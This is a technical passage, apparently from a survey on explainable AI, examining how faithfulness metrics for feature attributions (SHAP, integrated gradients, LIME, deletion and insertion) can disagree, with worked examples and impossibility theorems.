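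Multiplying every attribution by ten multiplies every sum by ten, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Adding a constant c to every attribution also leaves it unchanged, because the subsets all have the same size n and every sum therefore rises by nc. With n = 1 in the two-feature model, the attributions (3, 2), (30, 20) and (−1, −2) all have a correlation of 1, but their infidelity under the same removals is 0, 526.5 and 16. The third attribution even has the wrong signs, which imply that both features lower the prediction. A perfect correlation is easy to get with only two subsets, but rescaling the attributions or shifting them by a constant leaves the correlation unchanged for any number of features.

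This is harmless if the reader only wants to know which features matter more than others, but it is a serious fault if a lender reads the values as percentage points of default risk. Infidelity has the opposite problem, because its size depends on the units of the score and the size of the perturbations. Gradient times input had an infidelity of 15.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, but this doesn't mean its explanations were better on ImageNet.

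### Why a correct total is not enough

Sundararajan and colleagues made the total itself a requirement. Attribution completeness holds if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = s(x) - s(x')$$

Completeness requires a method's attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at a baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" describes this as a sanity check that the method's accounting is reasonably comprehensive, and considers it clearly desirable when people use the model's score as a number, for example to set insurance premiums. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness because adding up a function's derivatives along a path gives the difference between its values at the two ends, provided the function is smooth enough.

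Completeness fixes only the sum of the d attribution values, so errors in them can cancel. Overstating one feature by 1 and understating another by 1 leaves the total correct. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that every path from the baseline to the input yields a different complete attribution. In the two-feature model, raising x₁ first takes the score from 0 to 2 and then to 4, which gives (2, 2). Raising x₂ first gives (3, 1), and the straight line gives (2.5, 1.5). All three sum to 4, but the features tie in the first, while x₁ gets three times as much as x₂ in the second. Choosing among them requires further axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients are the unique choice, and they propose four new sets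 of axioms to replace it.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

The function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat served earlier as an argument for integrated gradients, because its gradient is zero at x = 2 and so gives x no credit. But if x is an applicant's income and the applicant asks whether earning slightly more would raise the score, the gradient is the better guide, because it correctly indicates that the score would not change.

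Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result about this kind of failure in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. A user wants to know how the score behaves when feature j moves within a distance δ of its present value and the other features stay fixed. The user chooses between two candidate behaviours, such as rising and falling, by applying a rule, possibly a random one, to the attribution alone. Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour. Sensitivity is the same quantity for models with the second behaviour, and is unrelated to sensitivity-n. Guessing the second behaviour with probability τ, regardless of the attribution, gives specificity 1 − τ and sensitivity τ, which add up to 1.

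The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- They are complete, with the baseline score averaged over a distribution if there is more than one baseline.
- They are linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and the usual implementation of SHAP have both properties. This implementation fills in absent features without regard to the values of the present ones. The proof does not cover the conditional version of SHAP that Lundberg and Lee originally defined, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it.

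There are also two assumptions about the setting. The baseline must put some probability outside the interval around x, and the class of possible models must include functions that follow either behaviour inside the interval and continue as straight lines outside it. Networks built from ReLUs can represent such functions. Under these conditions, every rule that uses only the attribution satisfies

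$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

so its worst-case guarantee is no better than a coin's.

The proof works by changing the model where the user is not looking. Take a single feature with x = 1, baseline 0 and δ = 0.2, and compare three models:

| Model | Score between 0 and 0.8 | Score between 0.8 and 1.2 | Complete attribution | Gradient at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | climbs from 0 to 0.8 | climbs from 0.8 to 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
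| Flat | climbs from 0 to 1 | stays at 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling | climbs from 0 to 1.2 | falls from 1.2 to 0.8 | 1 | −1 |

All three models score 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so completeness requires each to have an attribution of 1. The general proof extends this construction to any pair of behaviours and any attribution value by changing the slope of the straight line outside the interval until the model has the required attribution. For several features, the proof adds up functions like these and uses linearity to treat each feature separately. Suppose a rule answers "falling" with probability h when it receives the value 1. It is right with probability h on the falling model and 1 − h on the rising one, so the two probabilities sum to 1 whatever h is.

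The gradient distinguishes the three models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, over a small enough interval, a rule based on the gradient can determine without error whether the score responds to a feature, while methods that are both complete and linear do no better than guessing. The gradient's guarantee does not hold over wider intervals.

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) summarises the theorem as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem is different, because SHAP and integrated gradients meet both of its requirements, and the problem is what users can infer from their output. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a conflict between requirements: when features are collinear (they carry overlapping information), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete.

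### Beyond the worst case

A worst-case theorem might matter little for the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. In one example, the model is ax² − x, evaluated at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline is 0.9 or −0.9 with equal probability. A complete attribution is 0.19a − 1, while the slope at the input is 2a − 1. The two have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about 5.3, which happens in about 31% of draws. For a wider family of such models, with baselines centred on zero, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

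They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the model's actual response. In these 2022 experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test, both at predicting the direction of the response and at predicting whether it was large. Gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets and no better on others. On images, every method was close to chance. The theorem doesn't apply to gradients or LIME, so it can't fully explain these results.

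If the question is how the score behaves near x, the user can simply run the model near x. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this for a feature that the model ought to ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Suppose the score can't change by more than L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to know whether it changes by at least ε within a distance δ. The user tries n random values and concludes that the model uses the feature if any of them changes the score. This never raises a false alarm, so specificity is 1, and

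$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{n}$$

A score with a limited rate of change can reach ε only by moving away from its starting value over a whole stretch, and every query has some chance of landing in that stretch. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 0.92. For ten features varied jointly, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct querying is therefore practical for testing a specific suspicion about a few features, but not for searching through all the pixels of an image.

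### Which uses the theorem rules out

Defenders of SHAP and integrated gradients can reply that these methods were never meant to predict how the output responds to small changes in the input. Ancona and colleagues had already separated that question from the question of how much each input contributed to the output. Their example is a model of two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where C is the capital after ten years. If someone puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000. But an extra dollar would add $10 to C if put into the second investment and only $1.05 if put into the first. The two questions therefore rank the investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, points out that the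 answers even have different units, with the first in output per unit of input and the second in output alone.

The theorem doesn't address the second question. A complete attribution can still be a legitimate way to divide up the difference between a prediction and a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should define their task before choosing a method. This defense is sound, but accepting it means giving up many of the uses that made these methods popular. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival results.

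The theorem needs features with more than a few possible values, so it may not strictly cover a trial that either applies a criterion or doesn't. Inferring the model's response from attribution values is still unsafe. Suppose we explain the score s = x₁ − 2x₁x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1, at the input (1, 1) against the baseline (0, 0). Adding x₁ first raises the score by 1, and adding it second lowers the score by 1, so its Shapley value is zero. Yet removing x₁ from the input changes the score from −1 to 0.

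## An example in which three definitions reverse each other's rankings

Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each put a different explanation first, even for a model small enough to write out in full. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model of four features, each of which is either present or removed. The input to be explained has all four features, and its score is 20. The example also needs these scores:

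| Features present | Model score |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |
| one or none | 0 |

Removing feature 1 alone therefore lowers the score by 12, and removing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively.

Suppose three methods explain the score of 20 with the attributions (12, 3, 2, 1), (2, 4, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 4, 3). The infidelity test here removes one feature at a time, with all four equally likely. The first attribution matches every drop in the score, so its infidelity is 0. For (2, 4, 3, 1), the gaps between the attributions and the drops are 10, 1, 1 and 0, and the average of their squares gives an infidelity of 25.5. For (2, 1, 4, 3), the gaps are 10, 2, 2 and 2, so the infidelity is 28.

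Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two features with the highest values. For (12, 3, 2, 1), these are features 1 and 2. Keeping only those two leaves a score of 1, so sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19. Deleting them leaves features 3 and 4, which score 6, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 6 = 14. The same steps for the other attributions complete the table:

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
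|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1, 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2, 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different attribution first, and infidelity and comprehensiveness rank the three attributions in exactly opposite orders. Much of the conflict arises because features 1 and 2 together are worth only 1 without features 3 and 4. This gives features 1 and 2 the worst sufficiency in the table. It also gives features 3 and 4 the best comprehensiveness, because deleting them leaves only features 1 and 2. Yet removing feature 1 or 2 alone causes a larger drop than removing feature 3 or 4 alone.

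The model is otherwise ordinary. Adding a feature never lowers its score, and dividing everything by 20 would turn the scores into probabilities without changing any ranking. All three metrics are computed exactly, so there is no sampling noise. A fourth attribution could not be best on all three metrics, because only (12, 3, 2, 1) has an infidelity of 0, and it comes last on the other two.

Shanklin and colleagues use such cases to define a relation between metrics. Two metrics F and F′ are rank-non-equivalent if there is some model score s, some input x and some pair of explanations e and e′ of the same output such that

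$$e \succ_F e' \quad\text{and}\quad e' \succ_{F'} e$$

where e ≻_F e′ means that F scores e as strictly more faithful than e′. Ties don't count. A single rank reversal is enough to establish the relation, so it says nothing about how often two metrics conflict on real models.

### Attempts to remove the conflict

The metrics still disagree if we average over several lengths, which uses more of each ranking than a cut at two features does. If we remove the features one by one until none are left, AOPC is 13.2 for (12, 3, 2, 1), 11.6 for (2, 4, 3, 1) and 12.2 for (2, 1, 4, 3). The attribution that came last on comprehensiveness now comes first, because removing feature 1 early lowers the score so much. Insertion, starting from an input with no features, gives 8.0, 9.2 and 8.6, which is the same order as sufficiency and the reverse of AOPC. Averaging also creates a new conflict between comprehensiveness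 and AOPC, although both reward a fall in the score.

Another option is to merge the metrics. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, a 2025 paper on networks that process graphs, defines the degree of faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, where necessity concerns how much the prediction changes when the explanation is perturbed. The harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. We can apply this to the example by combining the share of the score that the top two features retain (0.05, 0.35 and 0.30) with the share lost by deleting them (0.70, 0.75 and 0.95). The harmonic means are 0.09, 0.48 and 0.46, so (2, 4, 3, 1) ranks first by a narrow margin. The ordinary averages are 0.38, 0.55 and 0.63, so (2, 1, 4, 3) ranks first. Merging the two scores therefore still requires deciding how much a strength on one should make up for a weakness on the other.

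Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) prove in *DeepFaith* that one attribution can be optimal on ten metrics at once, including deletion, insertion and a version of infidelity that uses correlation instead of squared error. The proof assumes that an attribution exists for which, whenever one group of features has a higher total than another, removing it changes the output at least as much as removing the other. This assumption holds when each feature adds a fixed, non-negative amount to the score, because those amounts can serve as the attribution.

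In the four-feature model, no set of attribution values can rank both single features and pairs by how much removing them lowers the score, if a pair's value is the sum of its features' values. To match the drops for single features, feature 1 must have a higher value than feature 3, and feature 2 a higher value than feature 4. Features 1 and 2 must then have a higher total than features 3 and 4. But removing features 1 and 2 lowers the score by 14, which is less than the drop of 19 from removing features 3 and 4.

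Guo and colleagues train a network to approximate the ideal attribution and report the highest overall faithfulness across the ten metrics on 12 tasks. This suggests that good compromises are often available. It is weaker evidence that a common optimum exists, because they also used all ten metrics to select the explanations the network learned from.

### A common form for the metrics

To locate the differences between metrics, Shanklin and colleagues write each one in the same form:

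$$\mathrm{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu_{x,e}}\big[\ell_{x,e}(\omega; s)\big]$$

Here ν is a distribution over comparisons, each pairing x with another input x′. The rule ℓ assesses the model's response to one comparison, and 𝒜 combines the assessments into a single number. Together, ν, ℓ and 𝒜 form a specification, Σ. We negate metrics for which lower is better, so a higher value always means a more faithful explanation.

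Shanklin and colleagues put eight metrics into this form and sort them into three families:

| Family | Metric | Input compared with x | What counts in the explanation's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | x after a random change | Predicted change close to actual change |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | x with n random features at the baseline | Predicted and actual changes rise and fall together |
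| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | x without the rationale | A fall in the score |
| Dependence | AOPC | x with its top k regions overwritten, for several k | A fall in the score |
| Dependence | PGI | x with noise in its top k features, for several k | A change in either direction |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | The rationale alone | A high score |
| Retained support | Insertion | A blurred copy with its top k pixels restored, for several k | A high score |
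| Retained support | PGU | x with noise outside its top k features, for several k | Little change in either direction |

Seven of the eight combine their assessments by averaging, and faithfulness correlation uses Pearson's coefficient.

Infidelity and comprehensiveness use the explanation at different points in the calculation. In the example, infidelity was computed from the same four comparisons for all three attributions, and the attributions affected only how those comparisons were scored. Comprehensiveness scores every comparison by the same rule, but the explanation determines which features are removed, so each of the three attributions was tested with a different pair of features removed.

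Without restrictions, one part of a form this general could contain almost any calculation. Shanklin and colleagues therefore require that the choice of comparisons make no extra use of the model's scores, and that the assessment use the model only through s(x) and s(x′). The combining rule may depend only on the assessments, and improving one assessment must never lower the total. The explanation must affect either the comparisons or the assessment. The rewritten metric must equal the original up to a positive rescaling and a shift, so that it ranks every pair of explanations of the same output as the original does.

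### Three possible sources of disagreement

Shanklin and colleagues borrow their way of sorting disputes from social science, where researchers have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish four levels, from top to bottom: a background concept with all its meanings, such as democracy; a specific definition that a researcher adopts; an indicator that puts the definition into practice; and the scores.

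Adcock and Collier imagine someone questioning a score of 5 out of 10 for Mexico's democracy before 2000. They might mean that the indicator doesn't capture the researcher's definition, or that the definition is a poor account of democracy. Better data would help only with the first objection. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same distinction to the evaluation of generative AI systems.

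Faithfulness metrics could disagree at any of three levels:

- Rival concepts. People may disagree about what faithfulness is. Fairness is a familiar case, which *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes as an essentially contested construct. For faithfulness, one camp might require that the model's internal computation run through the explanation, while another might ask only that the score fall when the explained features are removed.
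- Different specifications. People may share a concept that leaves some questions open and answer those questions differently.
- Measurement error. People may agree on the exact quantity they want and use procedures that estimate it more or less well. Two ways of approximating the same perturbation distribution would be an example.

Adcock and Collier note that indicators may disagree because they measure different things or because they are poor measures of the same thing. A rank reversal doesn't show which of these is responsible.

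### The argument for an incomplete concept

Shanklin and colleagues attribute the differences among their eight metrics to specification. They offer the common form as evidence, because all eight metrics check an explanation against the model's scores and differ in what they check, on which inputs and how they add up the results. They also give an argument that doesn't depend on the form:

1. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and accuracy can be judged only against a definite claim.
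2. Attributions and rationales do not fix the claim they make.
3. The general requirement to be accurate doesn't supply the missing claim. That has to come from the explanation's purpose and use.

It follows that the requirement is incomplete until someone specifies the claim, and that different specifications can give different verdicts.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second holds up against the objection that a SHAP value does amount to a definite claim, namely that it is the Shapley value of a certain function. If that were the claim being tested, every correctly computed SHAP explanation would be perfectly faithful, and testing could reveal only bugs and approximation errors. People who test SHAP for faithfulness want to know whether it supports some further conclusion about the model, and the definition of a Shapley value doesn't specify which one.

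Accuracy alone can't determine the claim, as the third premise holds, but an explanation's use may not fully determine it either. In Shanklin and colleagues' work on explanations for credit denials, the setting helps determine the baseline but leaves open how to treat interactions between features.

Adcock and Collier warn that this openness does not make every definition acceptable, because a background concept still limits the reasonable choices. For example, it rules out defining faithfulness as plausibility.

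### Could it be measurement error?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that measurement error doesn't explain the disagreement, because the common form reproduces each metric exactly. They conclude that the metrics define different quantities rather than compute one quantity with different precision. The four-feature example fits this, since more sampling would not change its table.

This rules out random error but not bias. Adcock and Collier discuss an indicator of democracy that includes the share of votes won by all parties except the largest. Anyone can calculate that share exactly, but critics objected that it partly measures the structure of the party system. Similarly, someone could argue that a model has one true degree of reliance on each feature, and that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can be calculated exactly but are biased measures of it.

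The either-word classifier is a better reply to this than the common form. In that classifier, "superb" is enough to produce the prediction, but the prediction doesn't depend on it. Both statements would remain true under a less biased measurement. Anyone who defends the single quantity would have to say what it is in this case and why it matters more than these two facts.

Some disagreements, however, are errors. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) compares a gold-standard explanation of a graph with an altered one that lacks the information about the label. One standard fidelity score was nearly the same for both, and two others were better for the altered explanation. Versions designed to handle out-of-distribution inputs ranked the gold standard first. The evidence is limited to one graph from each of two datasets, and it assumes that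 the model used the gold-standard part. If it did, the original scores failed to measure what they were meant to measure, and the corrected versions are better for anyone who wants to know what the model used.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) grades metrics by how often they score faithful explanations above unfaithful ones. This kind of grading relies on the same assumption. To grade the three metrics this way on the four-feature model, we would first have to decide which attribution is faithful, and that requires choosing a claim.

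*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that deletion and insertion rankings are highly sensitive to the choice of baseline. Shanklin and colleagues accept that this choice may belong to the specification or to the measurement. It belongs to the specification when a rejected borrower asks how their application differed from one that just qualified, because the qualifying application is part of the question. It belongs to the measurement when a researcher uses grey or blur only to make part of a photograph "absent", because both are attempts to do the same thing and one may work better.

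### Could it be a conflict between rival concepts?

The argument that the metrics do not reflect rival concepts of faithfulness is weaker. Shanklin and colleagues argue that all eight metrics share a standard of accuracy because each tests a claim against the model's scores. But the common form includes only assessments that use those scores. A definition based on the model's internal steps could not have been included in the table, so the metrics share this standard partly because of how they were selected.

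*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses systems in which a selector picks words from a text and a predictor sees only those words. Researchers commonly accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because they were provably the predictor's only input.

In one of Jacovi and Goldberg's invented examples, a system made up of a selector and a predictor classifies a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says its length disappointed the writer. The selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", but passes on only the word "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same answer. By the standard of internal steps, "disappointed" is a faithful explanation. A PGU-style test would count against it, because replacing "Iran", a word outside the explanation, with "Hawaii" would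 make the output positive. The two verdicts depend on different kinds of fact about the system, which is how Shanklin and colleagues describe a conflict between rival concepts.

Jacovi and Goldberg, whom Shanklin and colleagues cite as a precedent, call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They list claims that a reader might take highlighted text to make, such as that it supports the decision, that it is sufficient for the decision, or that the system selected it before deciding. Removing words can test the first two claims, but comparing final scores cannot establish the third, because it concerns the order of events inside the system.

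Differences in specification therefore best explain why these eight metrics disagree, though Shanklin and colleagues limit this conclusion to metrics for attributions and rationales. For those metrics, the useful question is which specification suits the explanation's use. Across a wider range of definitions, people may also disagree about what kind of fact would make an explanation faithful.

### What the form leaves out

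The form covers tests that keep the model fixed and vary its input. It excludes ROAR, which retrains the network, and any test that randomises the model's weights, because both change the model.

Circuits also fall outside it. Ablating an internal component can produce an output that the intact model would not give for any input, so there may be no x′ to put into the formula. The argument from missing claims might still apply to circuits, but it would need separate support, because the second premise concerns attributions and rationales.

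The form also preserves rankings only among explanations of the same output. Its rescaling can differ between inputs or models, so raw and normalised AOPC count as equivalent, even though Edin and colleagues found that normalising can change how models rank.

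## How the choice of neighbourhood and perturbation changes the verdict

Every faithfulness metric compares an explanation with the model on some set of inputs. Changing that set can reverse a ranking even when the model has only one feature. Take the score s(x) = x³ and explain it at x = 0 with a line through the origin, so that the whole explanation is one slope, a. The gradient at 0 is 0, which implies that x has no influence. Another way to choose the slope is to fit the line to the model's scores over a window from −h to h, giving every input in the window equal weight. The average squared error is then

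$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^3 - ax)^2\big] = \frac{h^6}{7} - \frac{2ah^4}{5} + \frac{a^2h^2}{3}$$

Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = 3h²/5. The best slope is therefore 0.006 for h = 0.1, 0.6 for h = 1 and 2.4 for h = 2. Here is how the gradient and two of the fitted slopes do in each window (low is good):

| Slope | h = 0.1 | h = 1 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the gradient) | 0.0000001 | 0.14 | 9.1 |
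| 0.6 | 0.0012 | 0.02 | 5.8 |
| 2.4 | 0.019 | 1.10 | 1.5 |

The order of the slopes in the widest window is the reverse of their order in the narrowest. These errors are also the slopes' infidelity when perturbations are spread evenly over the window, so a well-defined metric gives opposite verdicts depending on the window. Both verdicts are valid, because tiny changes around zero leave the score almost unchanged, while between −2 and 2 the score rises steeply overall. But the slope of 2.4 is inaccurate close to the input. At x = 0.5 it predicts a score of 1.2, while the model gives 0.125.

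LIME's width parameter σ has the same role as h. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) gives a copy at distance D from the original input a weight proportional to exp(−D/σ²). At a distance of 1, this factor is 0.78 for σ = 2, 0.37 for σ = 1 and 0.02 for σ = 0.5. Shrinking σ doesn't turn LIME into the gradient, because LIME switches features off completely. Instead, the copies with a single feature missing come to dominate the fit, and the coefficients, if unpenalised, approach the occlusion values. The variant C-LIME instead adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the features. For the cubic, C-LIME's slope is 3σ², which approaches the gradient as σ shrinks.

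A system that learns its explanations from a fixed sample of m real inputs can overfit if the neighbourhoods are too narrow, so that its explanations match the model on the sample but fail on new data. In *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) bound the gap between the error on the sample and the error on new data by a term proportional to a factor ρ, which measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It runs from 1, when all the neighbourhoods coincide, to √m, when none of them overlap. When none overlap, ρ grows fast enough with m to cancel the benefit of a larger sample. In their experiments on regression datasets, wider neighbourhoods reduced the gap. But widening them also makes the simple function fit less well, as it does for the cubic.

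### Explanation methods as local approximations

Yeh and colleagues had shown that several attribution methods minimise infidelity for particular perturbations. Han and colleagues extend this idea to eight methods, which they write in one form:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\big[\ell(s, g, x, \xi)\big]$$

Here 𝒢 is a class of simple functions, in this case linear ones. The perturbation ξ, drawn from a distribution 𝒵, changes the input x, and the loss ℓ measures how badly g matches the model score s on the changed input. The methods differ only in the perturbations they use and the target they fit.

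| Method | Perturbation | What the linear function has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Add Gaussian noise | Score |
| SmoothGrad (smoothed gradients) | Add Gaussian noise | Gradient |
| Gradient | Add Gaussian noise, with its width shrinking to zero | Gradient |
| Integrated gradients | Multiply the input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient |
| Gradient times input | Multiply the input by a number approaching 1 | Gradient |
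| LIME | Set random features to zero, with weights that fall with distance | Score |
| SHAP | Set random features to zero, with Shapley weights | Score |
| Occlusion | Set one feature to zero | Fall in the score |

Two methods can therefore disagree about the same prediction while each is the best available approximation over its own neighbourhood.

Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that recovers the model when the model is simple enough. For a linear model with continuous features, the methods that add noise return the model's weights. The other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, which Han and colleagues count as a failure. This seems too harsh, since weight times value is the correct contribution relative to a baseline of zero. Their other objection to zeroing features is more serious. For example, a model that computes sin(πx) scores 0 at both x = 1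 and x = 0. A test that compares only those two points shows no effect, even though the score reaches 1 halfway between them and changes by about π per unit of x near x = 1.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove that an explanation which fits in one neighbourhood must fit badly in another. Write ℓ_g(x) for the loss of a simple function g at input x, and let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any function in the class can achieve over the whole input space:

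$$d = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \max_{x}\; \ell_g(x)$$

Suppose an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε everywhere in its own neighbourhood. The theorem states that the same input has another neighbourhood in which the loss of g* reaches at least d, however small ε is. The proof is short:

1. Search the whole input space for the point where g* has its largest loss, and call it the adversarial point.
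2. Let the second neighbourhood be the straight line from the explained input to the adversarial point, with every position on it equally likely.
3. The line contains the adversarial point, so the largest loss of g* on the line equals its largest loss anywhere.
4. By the definition of d, no function in the class has a largest loss below d, so the loss of g* on the line reaches at least d.

If the cubic's inputs range from −2 to 2 and the loss is the absolute error, the line with the smallest worst-case error has slope 3. It is off by 2 at x = 1 and x = 2, so d = 2. The gradient's line has slope 0 and is off by at most 0.001 between −0.1 and 0.1. In the proof's construction, the second neighbourhood then extends to x = 2, where the gradient's line is off by 8.

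The theorem proves less than its name suggests, because an adversary chooses the second neighbourhood after seeing the explanation and may extend it to include an input that nobody would submit. The proof does not imply that the explanation fails in a neighbourhood a user would have chosen.

The bound also applies to the largest loss and may reveal little about the average loss. Imagine a model with inputs from 0 to 1 whose score is 0 except for a spike of height 1 and width 0.001 in the middle. Here d is about 0.5, since a flat line at height 0.5 has a worst error of 0.5. A flat line at 0 has a worst error of 1, but its average error is at most 0.001, so most people would prefer it. If the model belongs to the simple class, d is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

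Some explanations are still worse than others, even though the theorem shows that every explanation fails somewhere. For the cubic, a slope of −1 fits worse than a slope of 0 at every input except zero, where they tie, so the theorem does not justify choosing −1.

The verdict can depend on the neighbourhood even without an adversary. In 2022, Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a small network that estimates life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They perturbed the features that each method ranked lowest and counted a smaller change in the output as better. Methods did best under the kind of perturbation they use themselves. LIME, SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the features were set to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when Gaussian noise was added.

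### Baselines in deletion and insertion

*Back to the Baseline* found the same sensitivity in image classifiers. It compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion test replaced the top-ranked pixels with one of several baselines, including zero, the mean, random noise, shuffled patches and versions of the image that kept only part of its frequency content. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the baseline, so someone could make a particular method look good by picking a baseline that favoured it.

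The insertion rankings were much more stable across 11 baselines, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out of distribution for the network. Distance from the training data was measured between the network's internal representation of the altered image and the nearest representation of a training image. By contrast, most of the deletion score came from images fairly close to the training data. *Back to the Baseline* suggests that insertion favours whichever method brings the image back into distribution in the fewest steps. If that is right, the rankings agree because every baseline starts from an out-of-distribution image, and their agreement is poor evidence of faithfulness. On a second network, a vision transformer, the insertion rankings were slightly unstable too.

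Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to make the rankings more consistent. *Back to the Baseline* found that the rankings of 12 attribution methods by this combined score still changed across 10 baselines. It suggests that Blücher and colleagues found stable rankings because they left out the baselines that remove the most information.

The instability can occur even in a linear model, which *Back to the Baseline* also analyses. In a small example, the weights are (−3, −1) and the input is (−1, −5), so the model's score is 3 + 5 = 8. The deletion score is the sum of the model's scores after each removal, and lower is better. One version of the test sets each feature to zero, and the other adds noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, which raises a feature by 0.5 on average.

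| Order of removal | Scores with a zero baseline | Sum | Average scores with added noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, then 2 | 5, 0 | 5 | 6.5, 6 | 12.5 |
| Feature 2, then 1 | 3, 0 | 3 | 7.5, 6 | 13.5 |

With the zero baseline, removing feature 2 first is better because it contributes 5 of the 8 points. With noise, starting with feature 1 is better because its weight is more negative, so the noise lowers the score faster. Gradient times input gives (3, 5) and does better on the first test, while the absolute gradient, which is how Simonyan and colleagues defined saliency, gives (3, 1) and does better on the second. Both methods start from the model's exact gradient, which is constant because the model is linear, so a better approximation would not resolve the conflict.

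The general result for noise in *Back to the Baseline* has its sign reversed. Its appendix concludes that the best order starts with the largest weight. In the example, the largest weight is −1, so feature 2 would go first, but that order has the worse score in the table. By the paper's own definition of deletion, the most negative weight should go first. The absolute gradient gives the better order in the example only because both weights are negative. If both were positive, the noise would raise the score, and starting with the largest weight would be the worst choice. The correction weakens the claim that noise favours saliency in general, but not the main point, which is that zeroing ranks features by weight times value and this noise ranks them by weight alone.

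### Should the perturbed inputs be realistic?

One response to these problems is to require perturbations that resemble real data. Li and colleagues argue that adding independent Gaussian noise to each feature can produce inputs that break the dependencies in real data. A model may behave erratically on such inputs, and an explanation that tries to fit them may fit worse on the inputs that matter. The usual measure, which they call neighbourhood fidelity, tests the explanation g_x of a real input x at artificial inputs x′ nearby. They propose a mirrored version, which takes explanations made for artificial inputs and tests them at the real one:

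$$\mathrm{NF} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[(s(x') - g_x(x'))^2\big] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MNF} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x^{\mathrm{mir}}}\big[(s(x) - g_{x'}(x))^2\big]$$

Here N_x and its mirrored counterpart are distributions of inputs near x. The mirrored measure tests predictions only on real data, but the explanations it tests are for artificial inputs. A loan applicant's score on this measure therefore does not directly test the explanation the applicant received.

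For tests that remove features, the dispute is between two ways of filling the gap. Interventional removal draws the missing feature's value without regard to the features that remain. Conditional removal draws it from the values that occur together with those features in the data. Suppose a model's score is s = x₁, and the data contain a second feature x₂ that the model ignores. Both features are 0 or 1 equally often, and they are always equal. To explain the input (1, 1), we need the average score for each set of known features:

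| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
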